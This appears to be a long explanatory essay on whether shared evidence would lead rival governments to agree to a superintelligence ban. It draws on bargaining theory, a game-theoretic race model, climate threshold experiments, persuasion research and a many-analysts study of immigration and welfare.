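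In the $100 example, this can happen even if the two sides agree on every number. Suppose that whichever side attacks first wins 75% of the time. A surprise attack is then worth $55 to either side ($75 minus $20). No division of $100 gives both sides $55, so under any peaceful split at least one of them would do better by attacking. Superintelligence would create the same problem if, as Katzke and Futerman assume, it gave its owner a decisive military advantage.

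Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to rule out a peaceful agreement. Even in July 1914, when European leaders thought it very important to strike first, they did not reason that war was inevitable whatever they agreed, and they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. Fearon thinks shifts in power are a more common problem. A country growing stronger can offer its neighbour good terms now, but it cannot guarantee that it will keep to them once it can demand more, so the neighbour may prefer to fight while it still can. A government that expected a rival to build superintelligence soon would be in the neighbour's position.

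Laboratory evidence suggests that commitment problems are a more serious obstacle than private information when power is shifting. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) found that commitment problems sharply increased the rate of conflict, while private information made no significant difference. This suggests that openness about capabilities won't be enough for AI treaties if one side expects the other to become too powerful to be held to its promises.

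Fearon's last possible explanation is that the two sides can't divide what they are fighting over. Only one prince can sit on the Spanish throne, for instance, and only one country can be first to build a superintelligence. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing because governments can usually trade something else, such as money or concessions on another issue. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. That seems right for superintelligence. The leading country could promise to share the benefits, but the other side would have to trust it to do so after it had won.

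### When both sides expect to win

Governments may also fail to reach a deal because both are optimistic about winning. If each side in the $100 example is sure of victory, fighting is worth $80 to each, and no split of the $100 gives both sides that much. Like Harsanyi, Fearon holds that fully rational people disagree only if their information differs, so at least one side must know something the other doesn't.

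Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, used the reasoning behind Aumann's theorem to argue that even private information can't cause a war in this way. In their example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins an amount equal to the other's loss, and each also pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens.

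1. Alice rolls a 4. Against a random roll she would win more often than she would lose, so she is tempted to play.
2. But Bob would reason in the same way and decline with a 3 or lower. If he agrees to play, he has at least a 4, so Alice can tie at best. She should decline.
3. Bob should also decline with a 4. That leaves only 5s and 6s, and now a 5 can do no better than tie.
4. Only a 6 is left. Two players with 6s would tie and pay the fee for nothing, so nobody plays.

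Fey and Ramsay conclude that two governments should learn from each other's willingness to fight. If a government's opponent is also confident, the opponent has probably seen something that should make the government less confident. They show that this result holds under some failures of rationality, such as ignoring certain information, but not all.

However, the proof applies only when either side can prevent war by choosing a settlement. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Cause of War*, argue that two of its assumptions are implausible and show that relaxing either one makes war possible if the sides are optimistic enough. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, examine cases in which one side can start a war alone, and find that mutual optimism is then neither necessary nor sufficient for war.

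An AI race resembles the case in which one side can act alone. Unlike Bob, who can stop Alice's game by declining to play, a government can't stop another from building a superintelligence by declining to build one itself. The government with the lowest estimate of the danger may therefore go ahead, even if it should have reconsidered in light of everyone else's caution.

Jonathan Kirshner, a scholar of international relations, challenged the theory in 2000, arguing that informed experts regularly disagree about uncertain events even when they have the same information, because they have different ideas of how the world works. Two generals can study the same maps and troop numbers and expect different winners. If he is right, two governments could share all their secrets and each still expect to win a war.

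Fearon had already called it "entirely plausible" that analysts could reach different conclusions about something as complex as a war, but he classed this as bounded rationality, meaning people's limited ability to work through difficult problems. So the dispute is partly about what to call rational. For a treaty, what to call the disagreement matters less than how to resolve it. Exchanging intelligence could resolve a disagreement caused by secrets, but it would do little for governments that had the same information and different theories of how a superintelligence would behave.

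### A race between two governments

In a simple example, two governments have no secrets from each other, hold the same theories and priorities, and agree on every probability. Each chooses whether to build a superintelligence. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds and all goes well, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both build and all goes well, neither gains an advantage and both get 0. If there is a disaster, each loses 10, whoever caused it.

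Suppose the risk of disaster is 5% with one builder and 8% with two, because racing leads both to cut corners. A government that builds alone gets 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 on average. The government left behind gets −0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = −1.45. If both build, each gets −0.08 × 10 = −0.8. The table shows these results and those for risks of 20% and 25%.

| Risk with one builder / two builders | A government's choice | If its rival holds back | If its rival builds |
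|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 8% | Hold back | 0 | −1.45 |
| 5% / 8% | Build | 0.45 | −0.8 |
| 20% / 25% | Hold back | 0 | −2.8 |
| 20% / 25% | Build | −1.2 | −2.5 |

At the lower risks, each government does better by building, whatever its rival does. Building gives it 0.45 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −0.8 instead of −1.45 if the rival builds. So both build and get −0.8, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither built. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the governments are in it because they understand their situation.

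At the higher risks, a government that expects its rival to hold back does better to hold back too, since building alone now gives −1.2. But if it expects its rival to build, it still prefers to build, which gives −2.5, while holding back gives −2.8. This is the assurance game that Katzke and Futerman describe. It arises when the risk with one builder passes 9.1%, the threshold for a government with L = 10B. Above that level nobody wants to build first, but a government may still build because it fears that its rival will.

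Two governments may not easily escape this assurance game by talking, though Fearon thought governments in such games would. A government that secretly planned to build would also promise to hold back, because it does better if its rival stays out (−1.2 instead of −2.5), so the promise alone proves little. But governments need less trust as the danger increases. With risks of 20% and 25%, a government does better by holding back if it sees at least a 20% chance that its rival will do the same. With risks of 10% and 13%, it would need to be about 86% sure.

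When the risk is extreme, a government does better by holding back whether or not it trusts its rival to do the same. If the chance of disaster is 95% with one builder and 98% with two, a government whose rival builds gets −9.55 by holding back and −9.8 by building too. This is close to the situation MIRI describes, and MIRI's conclusion follows in it.

"They will sign once they understand" is right in that both governments have a reason to sign a treaty, since in all these cases both prefer a world in which neither builds. But they won't necessarily keep it. At 5% and 8%, each would gain 0.45 by secretly breaking the treaty, so it would need inspections and a penalty large enough to outweigh that gain. At 20% and 25%, inspections would mainly have to reassure each government that the other was complying. Understanding the danger would be enough by itself only if the danger were nearly certain.

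Both governments have to understand it, though, or the race still happens. Suppose one believes the risks are 20% and 25%, and the other believes they are 5% and 8%. The less worried government will build whatever the other does. The more worried one can see this and also builds, because it prefers a payoff of −2.5 to one of −2.8.

The result can change if the governments have different values. Suppose both agree that the risk of disaster is 5% if one of them builds and 8% if both do, but one regards a disaster as costing 100 instead of 10. That government will never build, since it gets −5.95 if its rival builds alone and −8 if both do. Its rival will build and gain 0.45. But the cautious government could offer its rival a payment of 1 to stop, and both would be better off. They would then have a binding agreement even though they still disagreed on policy. The arrangement would also give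 other governments a reason to threaten to build in order to be paid to stop, the kind of extortion that worries Moorhouse and MacAskill.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

So far the governments have known exactly how much danger each choice adds. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people know that a catastrophe is possible but not what will trigger it. They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and put them in groups of ten, without telling them that the experiment was about climate change. Each player could give the group up to ten poker chips that cost €0.10 each and up to ten more that cost €1 each. Every chip given earned each member €0.05. If the group gave fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15.

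Before giving anything, players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, and everyone saw the proposals and pledges. The pledges were not binding. Ten groups played each of four versions of the game.

- **Everything known.** The threshold was 150 chips, or 15 per player, and the loss was €15. Eight of the ten groups reached the threshold. In the other two, one player gave far less than they had pledged.
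- **Uncertain loss.** The threshold was 150, but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. All ten groups reached the threshold.
- **Uncertain threshold.** The loss was €15, but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. All ten groups suffered the catastrophe. Nine had given too little to have any chance of avoiding it, and one had a 7% chance.
- **Both uncertain.** All ten groups failed again, though three had given themselves a chance of between 9% and 20%.

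The groups that did not know the threshold proposed a higher target, averaging about 166 chips compared with about 150 in the other groups. But they gave fewer than 80, about half as many as the groups that knew the threshold. When the threshold was known, 98% of players gave at least what they had pledged, whereas 82% gave less than they had pledged when only the threshold was uncertain.

The players had the same information, the same money at stake and the same chance to talk, so a failure to share the facts can't explain the result, but the price of a chip can. When a group has already given between 100 and 200 chips and doesn't know the threshold, one more chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the €0.05 that every chip earns but pays €1 for the chip. The chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so each player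 would like someone else to buy it. When players know the threshold, "nature herself enforces an agreement", as Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. If the threshold is exactly 150 and the other nine players have given 135 chips, the last player's 15 chips cost €6 and prevent a loss of €15.

This reasoning also predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. A €1 chip pays for itself if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than €15 / (€1 − €0.05), or 15.8 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared ranges narrower and wider than this, with 100 players for each.

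| Threshold (chips) | Groups that gave enough to be sure of avoiding the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six groups that fell short in the 145–155 version still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. No group escaped in the 140–160 version, although its range was only ten chips wider. A modest improvement in the science could therefore make a large difference to cooperation if it reduced uncertainty below a critical level, but no difference otherwise.

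In real negotiations, the science may improve during the talks. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play a longer game in groups of six, with ten rounds of contributions. When players knew that the threshold was $120, 90% of groups gave at least that much. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, only 30% gave $120 or more. Other groups started with the wide range but received a warning halfway through that narrowed it to between $108 and $132. Of these groups, 70% gave at least $120, but with only ten groups in each version of the game, the difference from the 30% without a warning was not statistically significant. With a vaguer warning, only 40% of groups gave that much.

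People who know the threshold may also fail to cooperate if meeting it is expensive. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, a later experiment by Hurlstone, White and Newell with 750 people, found that every group met a known threshold when it cost half of the players' money, but only 64% did when it cost three quarters. A ban on superintelligence may be closer to the expensive case, because it would require governments to give up something many of them consider extremely valuable.

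Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be to escape human control. Judging by these games, governments could agree that such a level exists and that passing it would be terrible, yet each still build a more capable system. Disagreement about how terrible it would be might matter less, since groups cooperated just as well when the size of the loss was uncertain.

The players, however, each stood to lose €15, and a group can tolerate more uncertainty when it has more to lose. By the same formula, with €150 at stake for each player, the line would have been at 158 chips instead of 15.8, and even the range from 100 to 200 would have been narrow enough for cooperation to pay. Governments that believed extinction was at stake might therefore cooperate without knowing where the danger begins. But each would still have to expect the others to do their share, because in this game a player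 who expects everyone else to give nothing does best to give nothing too.

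## Experiments that give opposed people the same evidence

If understanding leads to agreement, people who start on opposite sides of a question should move closer together when they study the same evidence. For decades, many psychologists believed that they moved further apart. The best-known support for that belief was a death penalty experiment published in 1979 by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper.

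The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm views, half of them for the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty reduced murder and one finding the opposite. The students saw the results first, then the methods and some criticisms, and rated how convincing each study was on a scale from −8 to 8. On average, supporters of the death penalty gave 1.4 to the study on their side and −1.8 to the other, while opponents gave 0.1 to the study on their side and −2.1 to the other. Psychologists call this tendency to be harder on evidence one disagrees with *biased assimilation*. Supporters then reported that their views had moved 1.5 points further in favour, and opponents 1.7 points further against.

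Biased assimilation might occur without motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome, though it is often taken as a sign of it. Someone who already has good reasons to think the death penalty deters murder should suspect a flaw in a study that finds otherwise, just as the nuclear inspectors would suspect a detector that found residue everywhere. The reported shift in views in opposite directions is harder to justify, and would be much worse news for anyone hoping to persuade a sceptical government.

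### Whether evidence backfires

The experiment relied on students to judge their own change of mind, which people may do badly, and it had no comparison group that saw different evidence. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao's *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) concluded that genuine polarisation after mixed evidence happens, but infrequently.

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, dealt with both weaknesses. They first repeated the 1979 procedure with 118 Americans recruited online, and got the same result. Supporters reported moving 2.6 points further in favour and opponents 3.1 points further against. These people were part of a larger experiment that randomly assigned 686 participants to read two studies favouring the death penalty, two against it, one of each, or inconclusive ones. Comparing these groups shows the effect of the evidence without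 relying on people's own reports of how their views changed.

People who read two favourable studies believed more strongly in deterrence than people who read two unfavourable ones, by about one point on a seven-point scale. The difference was nearly the same for supporters and opponents, so people who called the unwelcome evidence weak still shifted their beliefs towards it.

Their support for the death penalty moved less, by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents, and the opponents' change was too small to distinguish from chance. In this small laboratory example, people changed their minds about a fact but mostly kept their policy position, presumably because many had moral reasons for it that a study of murder rates doesn't address.

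In a second experiment, 1,169 people watched short videos about the minimum wage and then said what it should be. The table compares people who saw two videos on the same side with people who saw one from each side.

| Starting view | Two videos for a higher minimum wage | Two videos against |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | +$0.60 | −$0.70 |
| Moderates | +$1.51 | −$0.93 |
| Supporters | +$1.40 | −$1.70 |

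The third experiment tested whether invented research findings would change views on gun control, using a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. The findings hardly changed anyone's views. The clearest effect was the opposite of a backlash, as evidence against gun control lowered support by about seven percentage points among people who favoured it.

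Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* corrected several participant counts and estimates but did not change that conclusion. The effects are averages, so a few individuals could have moved against the information.

### Whether skill with numbers makes it worse

A different worry is that better reasoners are better at defending what they already believe. If so, the officials best able to follow a technical argument about AI might be the hardest to bring to agreement. The most influential evidence for this worry comes from *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017).

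Researchers gave 1,111 American adults a table of results to interpret. In one version, the table showed how many patients' rashes got better or worse with and without a new skin cream. For example, 223 patients improved with the cream and 75 got worse, while 107 improved without it and 21 got worse. That means 75% of patients improved with the cream and 84% without it, so the cream did harm, although it looks effective because 223 is by far the largest number. In another version, the same numbers described crime in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers randomly assigned whether the correct answer was that crime fell or rose.

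Most people answered incorrectly. People who scored well on a separate numeracy test did better on the skin cream question, whatever the right answer was. On the handgun ban question, they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics. Among the highly numerate, people whose side the data supported were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than people whose side it contradicted. Among the less numerate, the difference was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people stop checking once a quick look gives them the answer they want.

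This finding has replicated poorly. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) report that one independent team, in Australia, reproduced it, six failed to, and three got mixed results. Members of Kahan's team had replied that the failures might come from small, unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand therefore tested a representative panel of 2,355 Americans on five political topics. They first checked with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. More numerate people did better by the same amount whether or not the correct answer suited their politics.

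People were still 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their political side, even though they only had to say what the numbers showed. So competence doesn't seem to make this bias worse, but it doesn't remove it. Two rival governments would probably read an expert briefing with some of the same bias.

### Why equal movement leaves the gap in place

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) draws on many such experiments to argue that opposed groups usually update in parallel, moving in the same direction and by about the same amount when given the same information. A typical article, advertisement or summary of research shifts opinion by around five percentage points. If 30% of one party and 70% of the other support a policy, and an article adds five points to each, support becomes 35% and 75%, and the parties are still 40 points apart.

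For one of Coppock's examples, he worked with Emily Ekins and David Kirby on an experiment whose participants included 518 policy professionals, such as Washington staffers, journalists and lawyers. Some participants read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul calling for a flat tax, under which everyone pays the same percentage of their income. On a seven-point scale, the article raised support for the tax by 0.52 points among Republican professionals and 0.29 among Democratic ones, although the Democrats' change could have been due to chance. The two groups started about 2.5 points apart, and the article, if anything, moved them slightly further apart.

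Evidence can lead two governments to an agreement even if it shifts their views equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged. If each would sign a ban at any extinction risk above 20%, evidence that raised their estimates from 10% and 40% to 25% and 55% would be enough. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro found in *The Rational Public* (1992) that American opinion often changes this way over the years, with many different groups moving in the same direction.

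Coppock's claim covers facts and arguments, but not messages about who supports a policy. Telling Americans that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually raises support among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats. Real events often mix the two. In September 2018 Christine Blasey Ford testified to the Senate that Brett Kavanaugh, a nominee to the Supreme Court, had assaulted her, and Kavanaugh denied it. Before the hearing, 42% of Americans did not know whom to believe. Days afterwards only 22% were undecided, and 73% of Democrats believed Ford while 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. Viewers had seen the same testimony, but they had also heard their own party's view of it. Opinion on an AI treaty could split in the same way if people came to associate the issue with one party or one bloc of countries.

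Hostility can also turn people against an argument. *Confronting Core Issues* describes an experiment that used a language model, GPT-3, to write arguments against the political positions each participant cared about most. Participants' views became more extreme only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

### A test that opponents designed together

Researchers also disagree about whether some political groups are less willing than others to learn from evidence. One camp expects conservatives to be more rigid, a second expects both sides to be about equal, and a third expects rigidity at both extremes. Members of all three camps designed a test together in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025). An adversarial collaboration is a joint project in which people who disagree look for what would settle the question. A moderator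 from outside the three camps analysed the data.

The team listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and unanimously accepted only one, which was how far people change their minds when they see evidence. They then ran two preregistered studies (with plans published in advance) of 2,455 and 3,726 Americans. Participants rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting the statements and rated them again. Some statements favoured Democrats, such as the claim that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents, and others favoured Republicans.

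On every topic, most people moved towards the evidence (58% to 68% in the first study and 54% to 67% in the second). Conservatives moved slightly less than liberals, with averages of 17.7 and 20.4 points in the first study and 12.8 and 14.7 in the second. People with extreme views also moved slightly less, though not on every measure. These differences are small compared with the overall movement, and they fit Coppock's account well.

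However, everyone in these studies saw supporting evidence, so there was no untreated comparison group. Some people may have raised their ratings because they guessed what the researchers expected. Between 11% and 25% lowered their ratings, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether they were reacting against the evidence or answering the same question inconsistently.

### When opposed groups came closer

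Coppock suggests that one of the main reasons groups disagree is that they have been exposed to different information. If so, giving both sides the same new argument would leave them apart, but giving each side what only the other had heard could bring them together, as happened with Ana and Ben once each could work out the other's test result.

Deliberative polling comes close to giving opposed people the same evidence. Organisers bring together a random sample of the public and give them balanced briefing material. Participants discuss it in small moderated groups and question experts from competing sides. In September 2019, America in One Room did this with more than 500 registered voters over a long weekend in Texas. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compared them with a control group that answered the same questions but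 did not attend.

The parties moved much closer on many of the issues that had divided them most. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for a $15 federal minimum wage fell from 83% to 59%. These changes are several times larger than those from a typical article or advertisement, but they took days of structured discussion.

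The organisers surveyed both groups again about a year later. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that attendees differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they voted, and attributes this to greater political engagement. The weekend therefore had a lasting effect, but greater engagement does not mean that attendees still agreed with the other party.

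Conversations with AI systems can also produce large changes, with much less organisation. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. A language model then argued against their reasons over three rounds. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. Belief changed far less in a comparison group who talked to the model about something else. The conversations therefore moved believers closer to people who reject these theories.

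Political persuasion by AI fades faster. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. Among participants contacted again after a month, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

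In the conspiracy experiment, the model argued for what the evidence supported, and people moved towards that view. In the political experiment, researchers assigned the model a side, and people moved towards whichever side it argued for. The second result shows that people can be persuaded, but it gives little reason to expect informed people to agree. Two governments that each consulted a persuasive AI with different instructions could end up disagreeing more.

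### A talk on extinction from AI

The experiment closest to MIRI's own argument took place at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk on why superintelligence would threaten human survival. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) analyses the 89 who answered a survey both before and after.

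Participants twice estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median crossed from "40–60%" to "60–80%". Most people (54 of 89) gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher answer the second time and 6 gave a lower one.

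| How much they had heard about the subject before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who already knew the arguments had less to learn, so it makes sense that they moved less. This supports ControlAI's view that a first serious conversation matters most, but it does not show convergence. Newcomers and experts gave similar estimates before the talk, and afterwards the people who had known more beforehand tended to give lower ones. Convergence would also normally require people with low starting estimates to rise more than people with high ones, but a person's starting estimate did not predict whether they would move.

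Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, which is too few to draw much of a conclusion from. Kestin and Soares suggest, as one explanation, that experts got more out of the counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values because they learn from human writing.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Their median answer before the talk was 50%, ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, although that question did not tell the researchers to assume unimpeded development. The study had no control group, so some of the increase may reflect what people thought the organisers hoped to hear. The speaker also co-wrote the analysis. A stronger test would randomly assign people to a talk by Soares, a talk by a capable critic, or a talk on something else, and ask them again months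 later.

How someone argues may matter as much as what they argue. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) studied 3,051 posts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a badge to anyone who changes their mind. Replies were more likely to earn a badge if they conceded a point or showed empathy, and less likely if they attacked the other person's assumptions or changed the subject. Replies that appealed to logic and evidence were also slightly less likely to earn one.

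They suggest that a concession builds enough trust for the listener to take the evidence seriously. In the terms used earlier, it may raise the likelihood ratio the listener gives to what the speaker says next. But nobody assigned these replies at random, so people may concede more when they are already close to agreement, and attack more when the other person is stubborn. Language models also did most of the labelling, with limited human checking. And the forum attracts people who are willing to change their minds.

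### From the public to governments

These experiments give campaigners good reason to brief politicians who seem hostile, because evidence rarely backfires and people can learn from an argument they dislike. But officials who decide on a treaty face conditions that survey participants don't.

One difficulty is that persuasion fades, while a treaty can take years to negotiate and has to last much longer. Coppock's *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* analyses 18 experiments. Across them, effects had fallen to about half their original size after ten days. Among the policy professionals who read about the flat tax, less than half of the effect remained. Repetition helps only for a while. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* reports on 2,588 people who read one or three messages about climate change. A week later, 83% of the effect remained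 for people who had read three, compared with 32% for people who had read one. After eight weeks the difference had gone, and only 6% to 8% of people were still persuaded. A ministry can employ specialists who keep making the case, which no survey experiment reproduces, but ministers are also replaced.

Officials also hear from the other side. In the minimum wage experiment, people who saw one video for a rise and one against it wanted a minimum wage of $9.30 to $9.99 on average, compared with $9.23 among people who saw neither. A government considering a ban on superintelligence would hear from AI companies and its own military as well as from MIRI. The effect of a one-sided briefing would therefore probably shrink after a full debate inside government.

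Finally, the participants had nothing to lose by changing their minds. A student who decides that the death penalty doesn't deter murder, or an audience member who raises an estimate from 50% to 70%, gives up no technology and takes no risk that a rival will cheat. Even the policy professionals, the participants most like officials, were only giving an opinion on someone else's tax plan. A minister who came to accept the lower risks in the earlier example of a race, 5% and 8%, could still want to build.

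## Research teams given the same data

In the persuasion experiments, participants read conclusions someone else had drawn from the data. Government advisers often have to interpret the data themselves, such as the logs of an AI safety test. Many-analysts studies test whether experts agree at that stage. Organisers give several research teams the same dataset and question, have them work independently, and compare their answers. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) traces the design to a study in which 29 teams tested whether football referees were biased against players with darker skin. The teams used 29 different statistical models, and their results ranged from modestly negative to strongly positive.

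Giving research teams the same data is a close test of whether the same information leads to the same answer. Every team has all the data, the analysts are trained, and they don't need a striking result to get published. But each team still has to decide how strongly the data support the claim, by choosing which cases to include, how to measure each quantity and what to hold constant.

### Immigration and support for welfare

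Breznau and his co-authors recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test the long-standing claim that immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Of the researchers, 83% had taught data analysis and 70% had published on the subject or on a relevant method. The teams first reproduced a 2014 study of 17 European countries, which had found no effect. They then received more survey data, covering 1985 to 2016, in which people said whether the government should provide jobs, health care, housing and other support. Each team extended the analysis as it thought best.

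No two teams got the same numbers. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reports that, at the 10th percentile of the estimates, one extra percentage point of immigrants in the population (from 10% to 11%, say) lowered support for the programmes by about 7 percentage points. At the 90th percentile, it raised support by about 5 points.

The organisers could explain very little of this variation, though they had expected to explain far more than earlier studies had because they recorded every step of each team's work. Expertise and prior beliefs barely predicted the results. More than 95% of the variance remained unexplained after the organisers had coded every decision they could identify, according to a summary of the study from DeZIM, a German research institute whose staff took part.

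In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) argued that readers should not be too alarmed. The teams could choose between several measures of immigration and six kinds of government support, so they were testing several hypotheses rather than one. Most results lay close to zero, as in the 2014 study. Much of the variation was within teams, since a team could report many models. The 2014 study's own 174 estimates were spread about as widely as the teams' results. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered that they had wanted to copy a common situation in social science, not to find the best test of the claim. In that situation, researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it.

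Engzell is right that the percentiles overstate how far the teams disagreed with one another. But officials often ask questions at least as vague as the one the teams were given. "Is this AI system safe to release?" could be tested in dozens of ways, and two governments' institutes could each choose a sensible test without noticing that they were answering different questions. One of the 73 teams decided that the data could not reliably test the hypothesis, and stopped.

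### Whether politics shaped the answers

Before analysing the data, the researchers said whether immigration laws in their country should be tougher or more relaxed. According to PsyPost's *158 scientists used the same data but their politics predicted the results*, Borjas noticed in the study's public data that these opinions correlated with the results.

Borjas and Breznau re-analysed the results of 71 of the teams, which included 158 researchers and produced 1,253 models. They classed 31 teams as pro-immigration, 31 as moderate and 9 as anti-immigration. On average, the pro-immigration teams found that an extra percentage point of immigrants raised support for welfare by 1.4 points, and the anti-immigration teams found that it lowered support by 1.9. After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' disciplines, skills, experience and size, the gap between the two groups grew to 8.5 points.

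They traced most of the gap to five choices:

- whether to combine the survey questions into a single score;
- whether to count all the immigrants in a country or only each year's net arrivals;
- whether to use a model that allows for differences between countries and years;
- whether to include every available country;
- whether to include the 2016 survey.

Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the lowest estimates on average, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the highest. Borjas and Breznau calculate that the five choices account for 68% of the gap. That figure is probably too high, because they scored each combination by the average result of the models that used it. When only one team used a combination, the combination's score was that team's own result.

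The 2022 analysis found no effect of politics, but it held the teams' modelling choices constant, which would hide any effect politics had by influencing those choices.

Other participants had also rated each team's design without knowing whose it was or what results it produced. They gave moderate teams the highest marks and pro-immigration teams the lowest. This may mean that strong views led to worse research, or only that reviewers preferred conventional designs.

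If the pattern is real, it is hard to defend as a sensible use of prior knowledge. Researchers who wanted looser immigration laws were about as likely as the others to expect that immigration would reduce support for welfare, and that expectation did not predict their results. So the estimates would have followed what researchers wanted rather than what they already believed. Borjas and Breznau suggest that researchers may stop searching once they find a result that makes an appealing story, much as Kahan and colleagues thought numerate people did with the handgun table.

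Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers and concluded that they were a statistical artefact. Their main objection is to the adjustment for academic discipline, which compares teams with a similar disciplinary make-up. A team that is alone in its category has no other team to be compared with, so it doesn't contribute to the estimated effect of politics. This effectively excluded four teams, with 80 estimates that went against the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl restored them, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they measured and weighted the results as the 2022 paper had.

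A blog post about the critique, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, reports that 81 of Auspurg and Brüderl's 84 models showed no significant effect. The other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants. Borjas and Breznau (2026) replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that there was no coding error and that the critics had presented no new evidence to justify changing the conclusions.

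Borjas and Breznau's own figures support part of the critique. In *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026), they report that without adjustments the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams is about 5 points, with a standard error of 3, so it could easily be due to chance. Adjusting for discipline alone raises the gap to between 8 and 11 points, depending on how they define the disciplines, and makes it statistically significant each time. The finding therefore depends on the adjustment. Borjas and Breznau defend it by arguing that disciplines teach different methods and may also differ in their politics. The critics answer that the paper does not explain why adjusting for discipline should reveal an effect that is otherwise invisible.

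Borjas and Breznau ran 883 models and found an effect in 88% of them, using a looser significance threshold than usual, while Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 models and found an effect in 3. The rates differ largely because the two pairs disagreed about which models were reasonable. In effect, the dispute is another many-analysts study, in which two teams took the same data on bias and reached opposite conclusions.

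The finding justifies further research, but it does not establish that the researchers were biased. Borjas and Breznau call it exploratory. Only nine teams were anti-immigration, and testing a pattern on the same data that suggested it makes a false positive more likely. A commenter on the blog post also points out that some libertarians favour immigration because they think it might reduce support for welfare, so it is not obvious which result a pro-immigration researcher would prefer. But the critique does not show that politics had no influence, because a study with so few anti-immigration teams could easily have missed a real bias.

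Even if Borjas and Breznau are right, politics was not the main reason the teams disagreed. In their main model, a team's politics, disciplines, skills, experience and size together account for only about 7% of the variation in estimates. Most of that variation would probably have remained even if all the analysts had been politically neutral.

### Fixing the method and then the data

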